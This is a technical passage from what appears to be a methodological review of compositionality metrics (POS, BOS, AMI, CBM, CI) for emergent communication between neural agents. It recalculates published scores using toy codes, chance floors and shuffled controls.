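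Passing the test also isn't evidence of compositionality. A newly trained receiver could learn the shuffled holistic code by memorising its 16 messages, because each is a different pair of words. The test shows how to interpret a low POS, but other measures are needed to establish whether the words have meanings.

### Different formulas under the same name

POS scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because the published definitions differ. The most serious difference is in what the score compares. Chaabouni and colleagues compare attributes, such as colour and shape, while Kuciński and colleagues define the compared items as feature values, such as red and green.

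Taken literally, this would give the perfect fixed-order code a score of 0. Its first word gives 0.81 bits about whether the object is red and 0.81 bits about whether it is green, so the best and second-best values are tied. All five toy codes get 0, because the four values of each attribute are equally frequent and the codes treat them alike. A worse code, whose first word showed only whether the object was red and whose second showed only whether it was a circle, would score 0.85.

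Kuciński and colleagues probably didn't calculate it this way, since they found that POS agreed with their other measures. Carmeli and colleagues also mix the terms, defining the most informative item as a "concept" and the second most informative as an "attribute". Their results fit the attribute version. The one-word codebook code for the 50 THING concepts has a POS of 1.000, whereas comparing single values would give a score near 0. The code with synonyms scores 0.801, which also fits. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.32 bits, and the published word counts imply an entropy of about 4.15 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.80.

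POS is hard to interpret for photographs, even if the agents use word order, because COCO labels such as "cat" and "banana" are kinds of object rather than values of an attribute that every photograph has. One can treat the first and second label in each phrase as attributes, but then the score depends partly on how the dataset lists its labels.

Kaszyński's formula divides the gap by the information about the best attribute instead of by the position's entropy, so each position's score is 1 minus the ratio of the second-best value to the best. Synonyms then don't lower the score, and the synonyms code gets 1 instead of 0.67. That may be an advantage if one only wants to know whether positions mix attributes. The average of 0.244 for the less orderly runs is also easy to interpret, since it means that positions carried, on average, about three quarters as much information about the second-best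 attribute as about the best.

The drawback of Kaszyński's formula is that a position can get a perfect score while carrying almost no information. Suppose a sender picks its second word at random 90% of the time and uses the correct shape word otherwise. The word then carries only 0.02 bits about shape and none about colour. The original formula gives this position $0.02/2 = 0.01$, but Kaszyński's gives it 1. In the trained agents' orderly runs, the two positions also fell short of the maximum, carrying about 1.08 and 1.32 units of information about their properties. A perfect position with five possible words would carry 1.61 if the units are nats, or 2.32 if they are bits. Only the original formula lowers the score for this shortfall.

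A smaller ambiguity is how to treat positions that hold the same word in every message. Chaabouni and colleagues ignore them, but their printed formula still divides by the full message length. If a sender always follows the colour word with the same meaningless word, the score is 0.5 if the second position counts towards the length and 1 if it doesn't. Anand and colleagues state that they average only over positions that vary, which gives 1.

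Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, avoid the name and use a simpler score, "Best MI". It is the highest mutual information between any position and any feature, without subtracting the runner-up or dividing by entropy. The toy codes show how the versions differ:

| Code | Original POS | Gap divided by best attribute's information | Single values instead of attributes | Best MI (bits) |
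|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Varying order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Holistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Best MI is the only one of the four that distinguishes the varying-order code from the holistic one, but a code can score high if just one position clearly encodes a feature. Talebirad and colleagues had language models invent codes for eight objects with three two-valued features, so the maximum Best MI was 1 bit. Models with a memory of only their last 20 rounds reached 0.939, although on average 75% of the objects shared their usual message with another object.

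## Scoring what each word carries in any position (BOS)

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (BOS) measures whether each word carries information about only one attribute, wherever it appears in the message. The varying-order code, which scores 0 on POS, therefore scores 1 on BOS. Chaabouni and colleagues designed the score for codes in which word order doesn't affect meaning, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

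The calculation replaces the word at a given position with a count. For each word $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in a message. One finds the two attributes about which this count gives the most information, $a_1^w$ and $a_2^w$, takes the same gap as in POS, divides it by the entropy of the count and averages over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{BOS} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\frac{I(n_w;a_1^w)-I(n_w;a_2^w)}{H(n_w)}$$

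If a word never occurs, its count is always 0 and has no entropy, so the fraction is undefined. The printed formula of Chaabouni and colleagues divides by the size of the whole vocabulary, but their published scores leave unused words out. One of their miniature languages uses four of the eight available words. By hand, these four score 1, 0.39, 0.13 and 0.13, which gives the published average of 0.42. Dividing by eight would give 0.21. (The formula that Levy and colleagues print doesn't divide at all, so a perfect code with eight words would score 8. This is probably a slip.)

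### The five toy codes

Within each toy code, all words have the same values:

| Code | Messages with a given word | Entropy of the count (bits) | Best attribute (bits) | Second-best attribute (bits) | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Varying order | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Holistic | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged words | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
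| Synonyms | 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.54 |

In the synonyms code, a quarter of the objects are red and half of the messages about them contain "ba", so "ba" occurs in one message out of eight. The entropy of its count is

$$H(n_{\text{ba}}) = \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.375 + 0.169 = 0.544 \text{ bits.}$$

For a green, blue or yellow object, the count is always 0. For a red object, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the colour therefore leaves an average of $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 = 0.25$ bits of uncertainty, so the count carries $0.544 - 0.25 = 0.294$ bits of information about colour. It carries no information about shape, so the word's score is $0.294/0.544 = 0.54$.

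The penalty for synonyms is smaller when attributes have more values. With ten values and two equally common words for each, the score would be 0.65. Carmeli and colleagues report 0.675 for codebook agents that had 20 words for ten handwritten digits.

BOS gives every word the same weight in its average, however rarely the sender uses it, so a single rare word can lower BOS far more than CBM. One pair of QT agents described the ten digits with 11 words and had a CBM of 0.999 but a BOS of 0.933. If the eleventh word was a synonym that occurred once in 1,000 messages, it would score only 0.29 and pull the average down to 0.93.

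### Attributes that share values

On pictures of two digits, the codebook agents that went through both training stages had a CBM of 0.95 and a BOS of 0.26. Carmeli and colleagues don't explain this gap, but it may come from how BOS is defined. The two attributes are the left digit and the right digit, and both can be any of the same ten digits, so a word that means "seven" is equally useful for either side.

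A smaller digit world isolates this effect. Suppose both digits range from 1 to 4, all 16 pairs are equally frequent, and the sender writes one word for each digit, using "ba" for a 1 in either position. "Ba" then occurs twice in one of the 16 messages, once in six and never in nine, so its count has an entropy of 1.25 bits. Once the left digit is known, the count depends only on whether the right digit is 1, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The count therefore gives 0.44 bits about the left digit and, by symmetry, 0.44 bits about the right one. The gap between these two amounts is 0 for every word, so BOS is 0, even though each digit value has its own word and CBM is 1.

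If this sender always names the left digit first, POS is 1. If it orders the words at random, POS is 0 too, and the receiver can't tell 12 from 21. So a low BOS can occur alongside a loss of information that CBM ignores. The codebook agents may have had this problem, since their POS on digit pairs was only 0.086.

The trained agents scored above 0 on BOS probably because the test had only 15 pairs of digits. Suppose 7 occurs in just one pair, on the left, and the right digit of that pair occurs in one other pair. The left digit then fully determines the count of the word for 7, while the right digit leaves some doubt, and the word scores 0.38. Such accidents depend on the choice of test pairs and are no evidence of a better code. The published scores hardly separate orderly codes from muddled ones:

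| Agents describing digit pairs | CBM | BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook, both stages | 0.950 | 0.260 |
| Codebook, second stage only | 0.539 | 0.287 |
| GS, both stages | 0.862 | 0.280 |
| GS, second stage only | 0.806 | 0.288 |

COCO photographs have the same problem, because both labels in a phrase come from one list of 80 categories. The six sets of agents that described COCO phrases had BOS scores between 0.231 and 0.295, while their CBM scores ranged from 0.535 to 0.750. The set with the highest CBM had the second-lowest BOS, lower than the set with the lowest CBM.

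This makes a result from Levy and colleagues hard to interpret. They translated codes for COCO photographs into English and found that translations tended to be worse for codes with a higher BOS and better for codes with a higher AMI. They suggest that words tied to single attributes produce detailed messages, which are harder to translate. That is possible, but photographs have no fixed attributes for BOS to separate, and the study translated only three codes from each of four games.

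### Attributes that correlate in a small test set

SHAPE has attributes with separate values, and its codebook agents reached a CBM of 1.00 after both training stages, but their BOS was only 0.84. BOS subtracts the second-best value, which Carmeli and colleagues say "can potentially skew results", and they give THING and SHAPE as examples. Their explanation identifies where the points are lost, but not why SHAPE loses so many more than THING, where BOS was 0.98.

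The likely reason is that the SHAPE test has only 34 of the 270 possible combinations of shape, colour and position. In such a small selection, attributes correlate by accident. If most of the red objects happen to be squares, the word for red also gives information about shape, and BOS subtracts that information.

A standard approximation gives the size of this effect. In a sample of $N$ independent observations, two unrelated variables with $k$ and $r$ possible values have an average mutual information of about

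$$\frac{(k-1)(r-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits.}$$

Here $N$ is 34 and not the 1,000 samples in the test, because repeating a phrase adds no new combination. The count of the word for red has two values and shape has five, so the expected accidental information is $4/(2 \times 34 \times 0.693) \approx 0.085$ bits. For the horizontal and vertical positions, which have three values each, it is 0.042 bits. BOS subtracts whichever of the three is largest, and the largest averages about 0.104 bits. With six equally common colours, the entropy of the count is 0.650 bits, so the expected score is

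$$\frac{0.650 - 0.104}{0.650} \approx 0.84.$$

The words for shapes and positions score between 0.83 and 0.85, and the average over all 17 words is 0.84, the same as the published score. The exact match is partly luck, because the approximation is rough for so few phrases. But the match still means the choice of test phrases alone could account for the entire loss. The zero-shot agents, which also had a CBM of 1.00 on these phrases, had a BOS of 0.84 as well.

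THING has 958 test phrases and ten values per attribute. The accidental information a word carries about any one of the four other attributes is expected to be only 0.007 bits, and the largest of the four values is expected to be about 0.010 bits. A perfect code should therefore score about 0.98, as the trained code did.

Comparing single values instead of attributes would also limit a perfect SHAPE code to a BOS score of about 0.85, but the POS scores already suggest that Carmeli and colleagues compared attributes.

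The small test set also affects how to interpret other SHAPE scores. When the researchers repeated the second stage with a single target, BOS fell to 0.606. That is 0.23 below the attainable 0.84, a much smaller shortfall than the 0.39 gap from a perfect score of 1.

### Pure words and missing words

Like a high POS, a high BOS can mislead because the score doesn't depend on whether every concept has its own word. The merged-words code therefore gets a BOS of 1.

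The codebook agents with four words for ten digits, whose CBM was only 0.399, scored 0.980 on BOS. The best dictionary pairs the four words with two, four, five and seven. Every four, five and seven in the test got its assigned word, as did 90 of the 100 twos. The other six digits had to share these words. The digit almost always determined the word, which is enough for a high BOS, but the receiver had to infer the digit from the word and usually failed. The same happened with GS agents that had 15 words for 50 concepts and a BOS of 0.963.

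The agents with 20 words for ten digits communicated far better but had a much lower BOS. BOS therefore gives higher scores to codes with too few words than to codes with too many, and comparing channels is unfair if one leaves more room for synonyms.

### Vocabulary size, repetition and the choice of symbols

Agents can also have too few words for a precise code that doesn't rely on position. Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, trained agents to describe objects at different levels of detail, such as "circle" or "red dotted circle". Across their datasets, the codes averaged 0.406 on BOS and 0.115 on POS. Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the agents preferred specific words for specific values, regardless of position.

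For objects with four attributes of eight values each, they varied the vocabulary from 9 to 36 words. Nine words are enough for a positional code, with eight for the values and one to mark an attribute as irrelevant. Giving every value its own word takes 32, so only the largest vocabulary was big enough. BOS tended to rise with the number of words, but POS and topographic similarity did too, so the shortage of words is at most part of the explanation.

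Chaabouni and colleagues, by contrast, found that BOS fell as they enlarged the channel. They consider this a weakness of BOS, since a good measure should describe a code's structure independently of the channel. The two results may be compatible, because extra words help until each value can have its own word, and after that they mostly make room for synonyms and stray words.

BOS counts how often a word occurs in a message, not just whether it is present, and this also matters in the game that Ohmer and colleagues used. Some of their agents filled the message by repeating a word when other attributes were irrelevant. Suppose a toy sender writes "ba ka" for a red circle and "ba ba" for anything red, and half of its messages leave the shape open. The number of times "ba" occurs now also shows whether the shape matters. If "irrelevant" counts as another value of shape, as it does for Ohmer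 and colleagues, each colour word scores only 0.53, whereas it would score 1 if BOS recorded only whether the word is present.

BOS also depends on what one treats as a word. If one splits the fixed-order code into letters, "b" and "k" don't affect the score because they occur once in every message. Each vowel appears in the syllables for one colour and one shape. For instance, "a" is in both "ba" (red) and "ka" (circle). The gap is therefore 0 for every vowel, so BOS is 0 for the letters but 1 for the syllables. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) uses this sensitivity to test algorithms that group characters into longer units. The test divides the BOS of the units by the BOS of the characters, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that the algorithm has found meaningful units.

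### Checking a low score

The most useful check is to calculate BOS for an ideal code on the same test phrases. This code translates every phrase with a dictionary that has a separate word for each concept. It should score about 0.84 on SHAPE and probably far less on the digit pairs. If the ideal code scores low, a low score doesn't show that the agents' code is bad.

Researchers should also report each word's two information values and its frequency. Both values are 0 in the holistic code and 0.44 bits in the small digit world. The gap between them is 0 in both cases, but the words in the digit world clearly carry information. Low scores on a few rare words suggest that the average understates how orderly the code is.

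A word can have two equal values above 0 without having a simple meaning. A word that occurs only for red squares gives 0.13 bits about colour and 0.13 bits about shape, because it stands for the combination. To distinguish it from a word for a digit that can appear on either side, one has to check which inputs the sender uses it for.

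## Testing the scores on a code without meaningful parts

A low score is informative only if codes without structure reliably score low. The holistic toy code is one test of this. Carmeli and colleagues provide another with trained agents, using a dataset they built whose pictures have no recognisable part for each concept.

The dataset, QRC, describes the same kind of objects as THING. Each has a shape, a colour, a size, an age and a material, for example "circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic". In THING, the sender receives these five values as a list, with one slot each, while in QRC it sees a QR code that stores the five words as text. A QR code also contains error-correction squares, which depend on the whole text, so replacing one word changes squares in several places. If the new word has a different length, it also shifts the squares for any words that follow. The QR codes for two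 triangles may therefore have no obvious pattern in common, whereas two pictures of triangles look alike.

The labels are the same kind of five-concept phrases as in THING, so all five scores work as before. The table shows averages over five runs for codebook agents in MREF, the game in which the sender sees only targets:

| Training | Accuracy | AMI | CBM | CI | BOS | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
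| Phrases only | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Single concepts, then phrases | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Single concepts only (zero-shot) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The agents that trained on phrases communicated almost perfectly, yet four of the five scores are close to their lowest possible values. AMI is close to its maximum, though its exact value varies a little within *CtD*. The text gives 0.95 and 1.0 for the first two rows, and a separate comparison of agents with one and with 20 targets gives 1.000 for both.

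*CtD* includes two messages from one of these codes, with numbers for the words:

| Phrase | Message |
|---|---|
| circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic | 37 1 32 43 38 |
| circle, red, massive, classic, leather | 13 27 25 34 36 |

If the sender used a dictionary, these two messages would share four words. They share none, so at least these two phrases don't have a common vocabulary. One pair is little evidence about the rest of the code, but we would expect to see pairs like this if the messages were arbitrary. If a sender picked five different words at random from 50 for each message, 58% of message pairs would share no words.

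The messages are informative despite their low scores, since the receiver found the right QR code among 20 distractors at least 95% of the time. Omoto and Taniguchi make a similar point about topographic similarity, which can be near 0 for a code that preserves all the visual content but gives similar pictures arbitrary messages. The words in the QRC code might even have stable meanings based on the black and white squares, which the labels don't describe.

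### Why AMI is close to 1

Carmeli and colleagues call the high AMI scores a limitation that needs further investigation. One reason the scores are high is that AMI gives any consistent holistic code a score of 1. A calculation that isn't in *CtD* shows that the size of the test set also affects them.

The test has 1,000 samples and 958 distinct phrases, so only 42 samples repeat an earlier phrase. Suppose 42 phrases occur twice and the other 916 once. If every sample had its own phrase, the entropy would be $\log_2 1000 = 9.966$ bits. Each phrase that occurs twice lowers this by 0.002 bits, so the entropy of the phrases is

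$$H(L) = 9.966 - 42 \times 0.002 = 9.882 \text{ bits.}$$

A sender that always gives the same phrase the same message, and different phrases different messages, has 958 messages with the same entropy. The mutual information is then also 9.882 bits. Now shuffle the messages across the samples. Nearly every message still occurs only once, so it still identifies its sample and therefore the phrase. The mutual information hardly falls, and its expected value is

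$$E[I] \approx 9.966 - 0.084 - 0.084 = 9.798 \text{ bits.}$$

A perfect score differs from chance by only 0.084 bits, all of which come from the 42 repeated phrases. Without the correction for chance, the shuffled code would score 0.99. The correction rightly lowers this to 0, but the corrected score depends on only 42 pairs of messages.

The table shows what happens if the sender treats some repeated phrases inconsistently. In every row, each message belongs to just one phrase:

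| Repeated phrases with the same message both times | Distinct messages | AMI, larger entropy | AMI, average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 958 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 979 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use different denominators in the AMI formula. Carmeli and colleagues print the version that divides by the larger of the two entropies, but they appear to have computed their scores by dividing by the average. Their code with four words for ten digits shows this most clearly. Four words can carry at most 2 bits, and the digits have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the printed formula can't give more than $2/3.32 = 0.60$, but the published AMI is 0.664. The AMI scores in *CtD* are therefore somewhat higher than the printed formula would give whenever the two entropies differ.

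With the average in the denominator, and as long as hardly any message occurs more than twice, the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{AMI} \approx \frac{2s}{42 + d}$$

where $s$ is the number of repeated phrases that get the same message both times, and $d$ is 1,000 minus the number of distinct messages. No word or concept appears in this formula. A sender with a perfect dictionary that put its five words in random order would choose the same order twice only once in 120 times. It would score close to 0, while the QRC code scores 1.

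In MREF, consistency is also easy to achieve. The five concepts fully determine the QR code, so the sender's 20 targets are identical, and the sender gets the same input whenever a phrase recurs. A codebook sender should then send the same message again. If it does, it loses points only when it uses one message for different phrases. Four or five such cases are enough to lower the score to 0.95, which may explain the small differences within *CtD*.

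In DIFF, the sender also sees 20 distractors, which change from one turn to the next. If AMI depends on repeats, it should be lower there, even if the words are no less meaningful. This is what happened. The table includes agents with the other two channels, and all but the first row are for agents that trained only on phrases:

| Game and channel | Distinct messages | Accuracy | AMI | CBM | CI |
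|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MREF, codebook | 958 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.172 | 0.013 |
| MREF, QT | 968 | 0.973 | 0.514 | 0.170 | 0.013 |
| MREF, GS | 214 | 0.766 | 0.041 | 0.173 | 0.026 |
| DIFF, codebook | 986 | 0.916 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.011 |

AMI ranges from 0.04 to 1.00, while CBM stays at 0.17. The formula above implies that the DIFF sender used the same message both times for only about eight of the 42 repeated phrases.

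With QT, the sender produced 968 different messages for 958 phrases, so it must have given at least one phrase more than one message, although the input for a given phrase should have been identical each time. Perhaps some randomness remains in this channel during testing. Identical inputs therefore don't guarantee a high AMI with every channel.

The same weakness can also lower a good code's AMI. On THING, codebook agents in DIFF had an almost perfect dictionary, with a CBM of 0.970 after both training stages, but their AMI was only 0.619, much lower than that of a code with no visible dictionary. They wrote 981 different messages, which would fit an AMI of 0.62 if about 19 of the 42 repeated phrases got the same message twice.

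### Why CBM is 0.17 and not 0

Chance alone can explain nearly all of the QRC code's CBM of 0.17, so the score is weak evidence of structure. *CtD* doesn't include this calculation either.

There are 50 words and 50 concepts, and each message and phrase contains five of them. If the sender uses all words equally often, each word occurs in about 100 of the 1,000 messages, and each concept in about 100 of the 1,000 phrases. A word and a concept with no connection should then coincide in

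$$1000 \times \frac{100}{1000} \times \frac{100}{1000} = 10$$

samples. A dictionary written down before the test would have 50 pairs with about ten matches each, or 500 matches out of 5,000. That gives a score of 0.10, the same as the floor for unlimited data.

But CBM fits its dictionary to the data. The number of times a word and a concept coincide varies around 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and each word can be paired with any of 50 concepts. If each word were paired with the concept it coincided with most often, it would have 16.8 matches on average. Some words share the same best concept, so the best one-to-one pairing gives slightly fewer matches per word, roughly 16. The expected score is therefore about 0.16.

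For agents that trained on QRC phrases, most published scores lie between 0.166 and 0.173. Uneven use of the words or a weak link between words and concepts could explain the small remaining difference. Either way, the matching would produce a complete dictionary with 50 entries, almost all of them paired by chance. QT agents that went through both training stages scored higher, at 0.222, but their CI was only 0.014, about as low as for the other agents. The QT agents may have repeated words within messages, which would make chance pairs count several times.

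Carmeli and colleagues noted in 2024 that CBM can't reach 0. Their lower bound is the count of the single strongest word–concept pair divided by the total. In this example, the strongest of the 2,500 pairs would have a count of about 21, so the bound would be $21/5000 = 0.004$. This bound is correct but far below any score one would see in practice, because the matching adds up the counts of 50 pairs.

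CBM is positive even when a sender's messages carry no information about the objects. GS agents that went through both training stages on QRC ended up sending the same five-word message for every object, and their published CBM was 0.116. The best pairing for such a sender assigns its five words to the five most frequent concepts. The 50 concepts occur in 100 phrases each on average, but the five most frequent should average about 116 by chance. The expected score is therefore $5 \times 116/5000 = 0.116$, which matches the published value.

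The floor depends on how many different phrases the test contains. With ten times as many, lucky pairs would stand out less and the floor would fall from 0.16 to about 0.12. Repeating the same phrases wouldn't lower it, because a consistent sender would produce the same lucky pairs again.

A structureless code gets much lower scores on the other word-based measures. With unlimited data and equal starting values, a code of this size would have a CI of $1/50 \times 1/50 = 0.0004$. The published values are higher, at about 0.01, probably because the translation model also fits some accidental pairs. Accidental differences between attributes should produce a BOS of about 0.005, and the codebook agents in MREF scored 0.006 and 0.008. A CI or BOS of 0.01 is therefore easy to recognise as close to zero, but a CBM of 0.17 has to be compared with the score of a structureless code.

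One can make this comparison by applying AMI's form of correction, $(\text{score} - \text{floor})/(1 - \text{floor})$, to CBM. With a floor of 0.16, the QRC code has a corrected score of about 0.01. The muddled THING code of codebook agents that skipped the first stage had a CBM of 0.25 on a test of the same size, so its corrected score is about 0.11, which is low but above chance.

### More structure and less success

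The zero-shot agents show that CBM, CI and BOS can detect structure in messages about QR codes when there is some. These agents had trained only on single concepts, but their CBM on whole QRC phrases was 0.52, or about 0.43 after correction for the floor. Their CI and BOS were also far above those of the other agents.

The QR codes evidently contain patterns from which a network can recognise a concept. In DIFF, codebook agents that learned single concepts from the codes reached 92.9% accuracy (guessing yields 50%) and a CBM of 0.894. "No visible part" describes how the codes look to people, and is only partly true for a network.

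However, the more structured code worked less well in the game. Zero-shot agents found the right target 48% of the time, compared with 95% for agents that continued training on phrases. The further training also reduced CBM from 0.52 to the floor, so the agents in effect gave up a partial dictionary for a code that worked better.

In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved that a code can solve a target-picking game optimally even if its messages are arbitrary. Their proof assumes a finite set of messages, randomly chosen distractors and a receiver that can learn any rule. Such a receiver can work out which candidates would get the message it has just read, so it fails only when a distractor would get the same message as the target. Performance therefore depends only on how often each message occurs, not on whether objects with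 the same message have anything in common. The best codes use all messages equally often.

The GS agents' code had only 214 messages for 958 phrases, so most messages had to cover several objects. But if the messages were equally common, then in about 91% of rounds none of the 20 distractors would share the target's message. An ideal receiver could therefore do better than the 76.6% these agents achieved, even if the code had no word for "red" or "circle".

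The proof shows only what is possible. Real networks can't learn every rule, and on THING the same two-stage training led to a perfect dictionary. But Ben Zion and colleagues found the pattern in practice, using pictures of coloured shapes. Agents trained to pick out a target identified it among 41 candidates 62% of the time and had a topographic similarity of 0.09. Agents trained to reconstruct the picture identified the target only 32% of the time but had a topographic similarity of 0.34. Success in a target-picking game is therefore poor evidence of compositionality.

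### Shuffled controls

Calculating a floor by hand requires assumptions about how often the sender uses each word. Shuffling the real messages and scoring them again is easier and more accurate. There are two ways to shuffle them, and each tests something different.

The first is to shuffle the messages across all samples, as in AMI's correction for chance. AMI then falls to about 0, and CBM falls to its floor. Repeating the shuffle, say, 100 times gives the range of each score under chance. A score well above that range on the unshuffled messages is evidence that the messages are related to the phrases.

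The second control shuffles the messages across phrases. All the messages for each phrase, such as "circle, red, massive, classic, ceramic", move to a different phrase that occurs equally often. If the original sender was consistent, the shuffled one is too, but similar phrases no longer have similar messages. The result is a holistic code made from the agents' own messages, so a score is evidence of meaningful parts only if it exceeds the score for this control. For the perfect THING code, CBM would drop from 1.00 to about 0.16. AMI would stay the same for any code, because it ignores what messages and phrases consist of.

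Ben Zion and colleagues used a control of the first kind to study whether inputs with the same message resemble each other. They measured how much the inputs for each message varied, then reassigned the inputs at random while keeping the number per message. On handwritten digits, the variation was 372 for agents trained on reconstruction and 1,226 for those trained to pick a target. But the reconstruction agents used 2,524 messages and the others only 402, so they had fewer inputs per message, and smaller sets of inputs vary less even when assigned at random. After shuffling, the variation was 1,030 and 1,785, so the original codes had 64% and 31% less variation than their controls. The reconstruction agents still did better, but much of the original gap came from the number of messages.

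Other researchers have used simpler reference points. Kuciński and colleagues calculated the topographic similarity of random one-to-one codes with two-word messages. It was at most 0.2 when the vocabulary had five words. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) compared its results with shuffled and random messages, but created each baseline for only one training run.

Omoto and Taniguchi tested their picture-reconstruction score with random messages and with one fixed message for all photographs. When the image-recognition model CLIP judged the similarity of the pictures, the emergent messages scored 0.638, random messages 0.485 and the fixed message 0.492. The two baselines make 0.638 less impressive than it looks on its own.

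But a shuffled control can't make up for a test with too few repeats. Testing each of the 958 phrases ten times would make AMI informative on a dataset like QRC, because the difference between a perfect score and chance would be about 3.3 bits instead of 0.084. Testing only 100 phrases ten times each would help AMI about as much, but it would raise CBM's floor and cause more accidental correlations between attributes, which lower BOS.

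The repeats should also differ in something that doesn't affect the phrase. With photographs or coloured shapes, one can show the sender new pictures with the same label. The QR format allows several valid pictures of the same text, since the squares also depend on the level of error correction and on which of eight masking patterns is used. If a sender used the same message for all these pictures, AMI would at least show that it recognised the phrase and not just one arrangement of squares.

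## Comparing the scores on trained agents

The toy codes already show how far the five scores can disagree:

| Code | AMI | CBM | CI | POS | BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Varying order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Holistic | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

CBM and CI differ only on the holistic code, so they should agree more closely on trained agents than any other pair of scores. AMI should agree with them unless the agents' code is holistic, and POS should differ from the others whenever word order is free. The published results roughly fit these expectations, but how well two scores agree depends heavily on which agents one includes.

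### Correlations between the scores

In an appendix to *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues report five correlations between the scores. The appendix doesn't say which results went into them or which coefficient the researchers used. The likely source is the study's main table, which covers 45 sets of agents: 15 that described single concepts in one word and 30 that described whole phrases. Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, gives similar values for that table:

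| Scores | Published | Main table, all agents | Main table, phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI and CBM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| BOS and CI | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AMI and CBM | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| AMI and CI | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| BOS and CBM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| POS and BOS | – | 0.86 | 0.27 |

The last row shows how pooling one-word and multi-word codes can mislead. POS and BOS hardly agree among the agents that described phrases, but they seem to agree very well across all agents because both scores are much higher for one-word codes. POS averages about 0.85 for one-word codes and 0.10 for the others, and BOS about 0.8 and 0.18. On a scatter plot, the one-word codes therefore form a cluster at the top right, and most of the others form one at the bottom left. A line through two such clusters fits well even if the points within each are scattered at random.

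Chaabouni and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 0.31, between POS and BOS in their reconstruction game, where every object had at least two attributes. This is a rank correlation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 0.31 is probably a better guide to multi-word codes than 0.86.

Pooling slightly lowers the correlation between BOS and CBM because the two groups follow different lines. A one-word code can have a BOS near 1 and a CBM of 0.34, while a code for pairs of digits can have a BOS of 0.26 and a CBM of 0.95.

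The correlation between scores also depends on which datasets are included. AMI and CBM correlate at 0.65 among the codes for phrases, but at 0.87 without QRC, where some codes have an AMI near 1 and a CBM of 0.17. The two scores agree quite well on codes that range from muddled to orderly, but this doesn't show whether they agree on a consistent code without meaningful words.

Even the 0.87 partly reflects differences between the tests. Muddled codes get a CBM of about 0.25 on THING and about 0.5 on SHAPE, partly because chance pairings raise CBM more when there are few phrases, and their AMI is also higher on SHAPE. Within a single dataset, the agreement can be much weaker. For the six sets of agents that described pairs of objects in COCO photographs, AMI and CBM correlate at only 0.17, and CI and CBM, the best-matched pair overall, correlate at 0.14. Six codes are too few for a precise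 estimate, but someone choosing between channels on COCO has only these six to compare.

In 2024, Carmeli and colleagues reported correlations of 0.70 and 0.79 between AMI and CBM. They calculated these without mixing datasets, but still combined one-word and four-word codes.

Kuciński and colleagues found much better agreement. They trained agents to describe objects with two attributes while random errors changed some of the words on the way to the receiver. Topographic similarity, CI, POS and a fourth measure all improved as the error rate rose from zero to a moderate level, then got worse as it rose further. The codes in that game could differ in fewer ways because each message had exactly two words, which the network chose independently. Scores are likely to agree when the agents' design rules out most of the ways a code can depart from the ideal.

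### Too few words and too many

A high correlation can also hide reversals, where one score ranks code A above code B and another ranks B above A. The clearest cases in *CtD* are codes for single concepts with the wrong number of words:

| Code | Words | Concepts | Accuracy | AMI | POS | BOS | CI | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THING, GS | 15 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
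| THING, QT | 58 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Digits, small codebook | 4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Digits, large codebook | 20 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

POS and BOS are higher for the GS code than for the QT code, and higher for the four-word code than for the 20-word code. AMI, CI, CBM and accuracy rank both pairs the other way. A researcher who chose a codebook by its BOS would pick the one whose receiver is wrong two-thirds of the time.

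The scores' different denominators explain most of this. Identifying one of 50 equally common concepts takes 5.6 bits, but a choice among 15 words can carry at most 3.9 bits. POS divides the word's information about the concept by the word's entropy. The GS sender nearly always used the same word for the same concept, so almost all of that entropy was information about the concept, and POS was 0.99. The formula doesn't include the bits that the message lacked. BOS does the same calculation for each word's count.

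AMI also depends on the entropy of the phrases, so the missing bits lower it. The published scores use the average of the two entropies in the denominator, so AMI can't exceed about 0.8 with 15 words.

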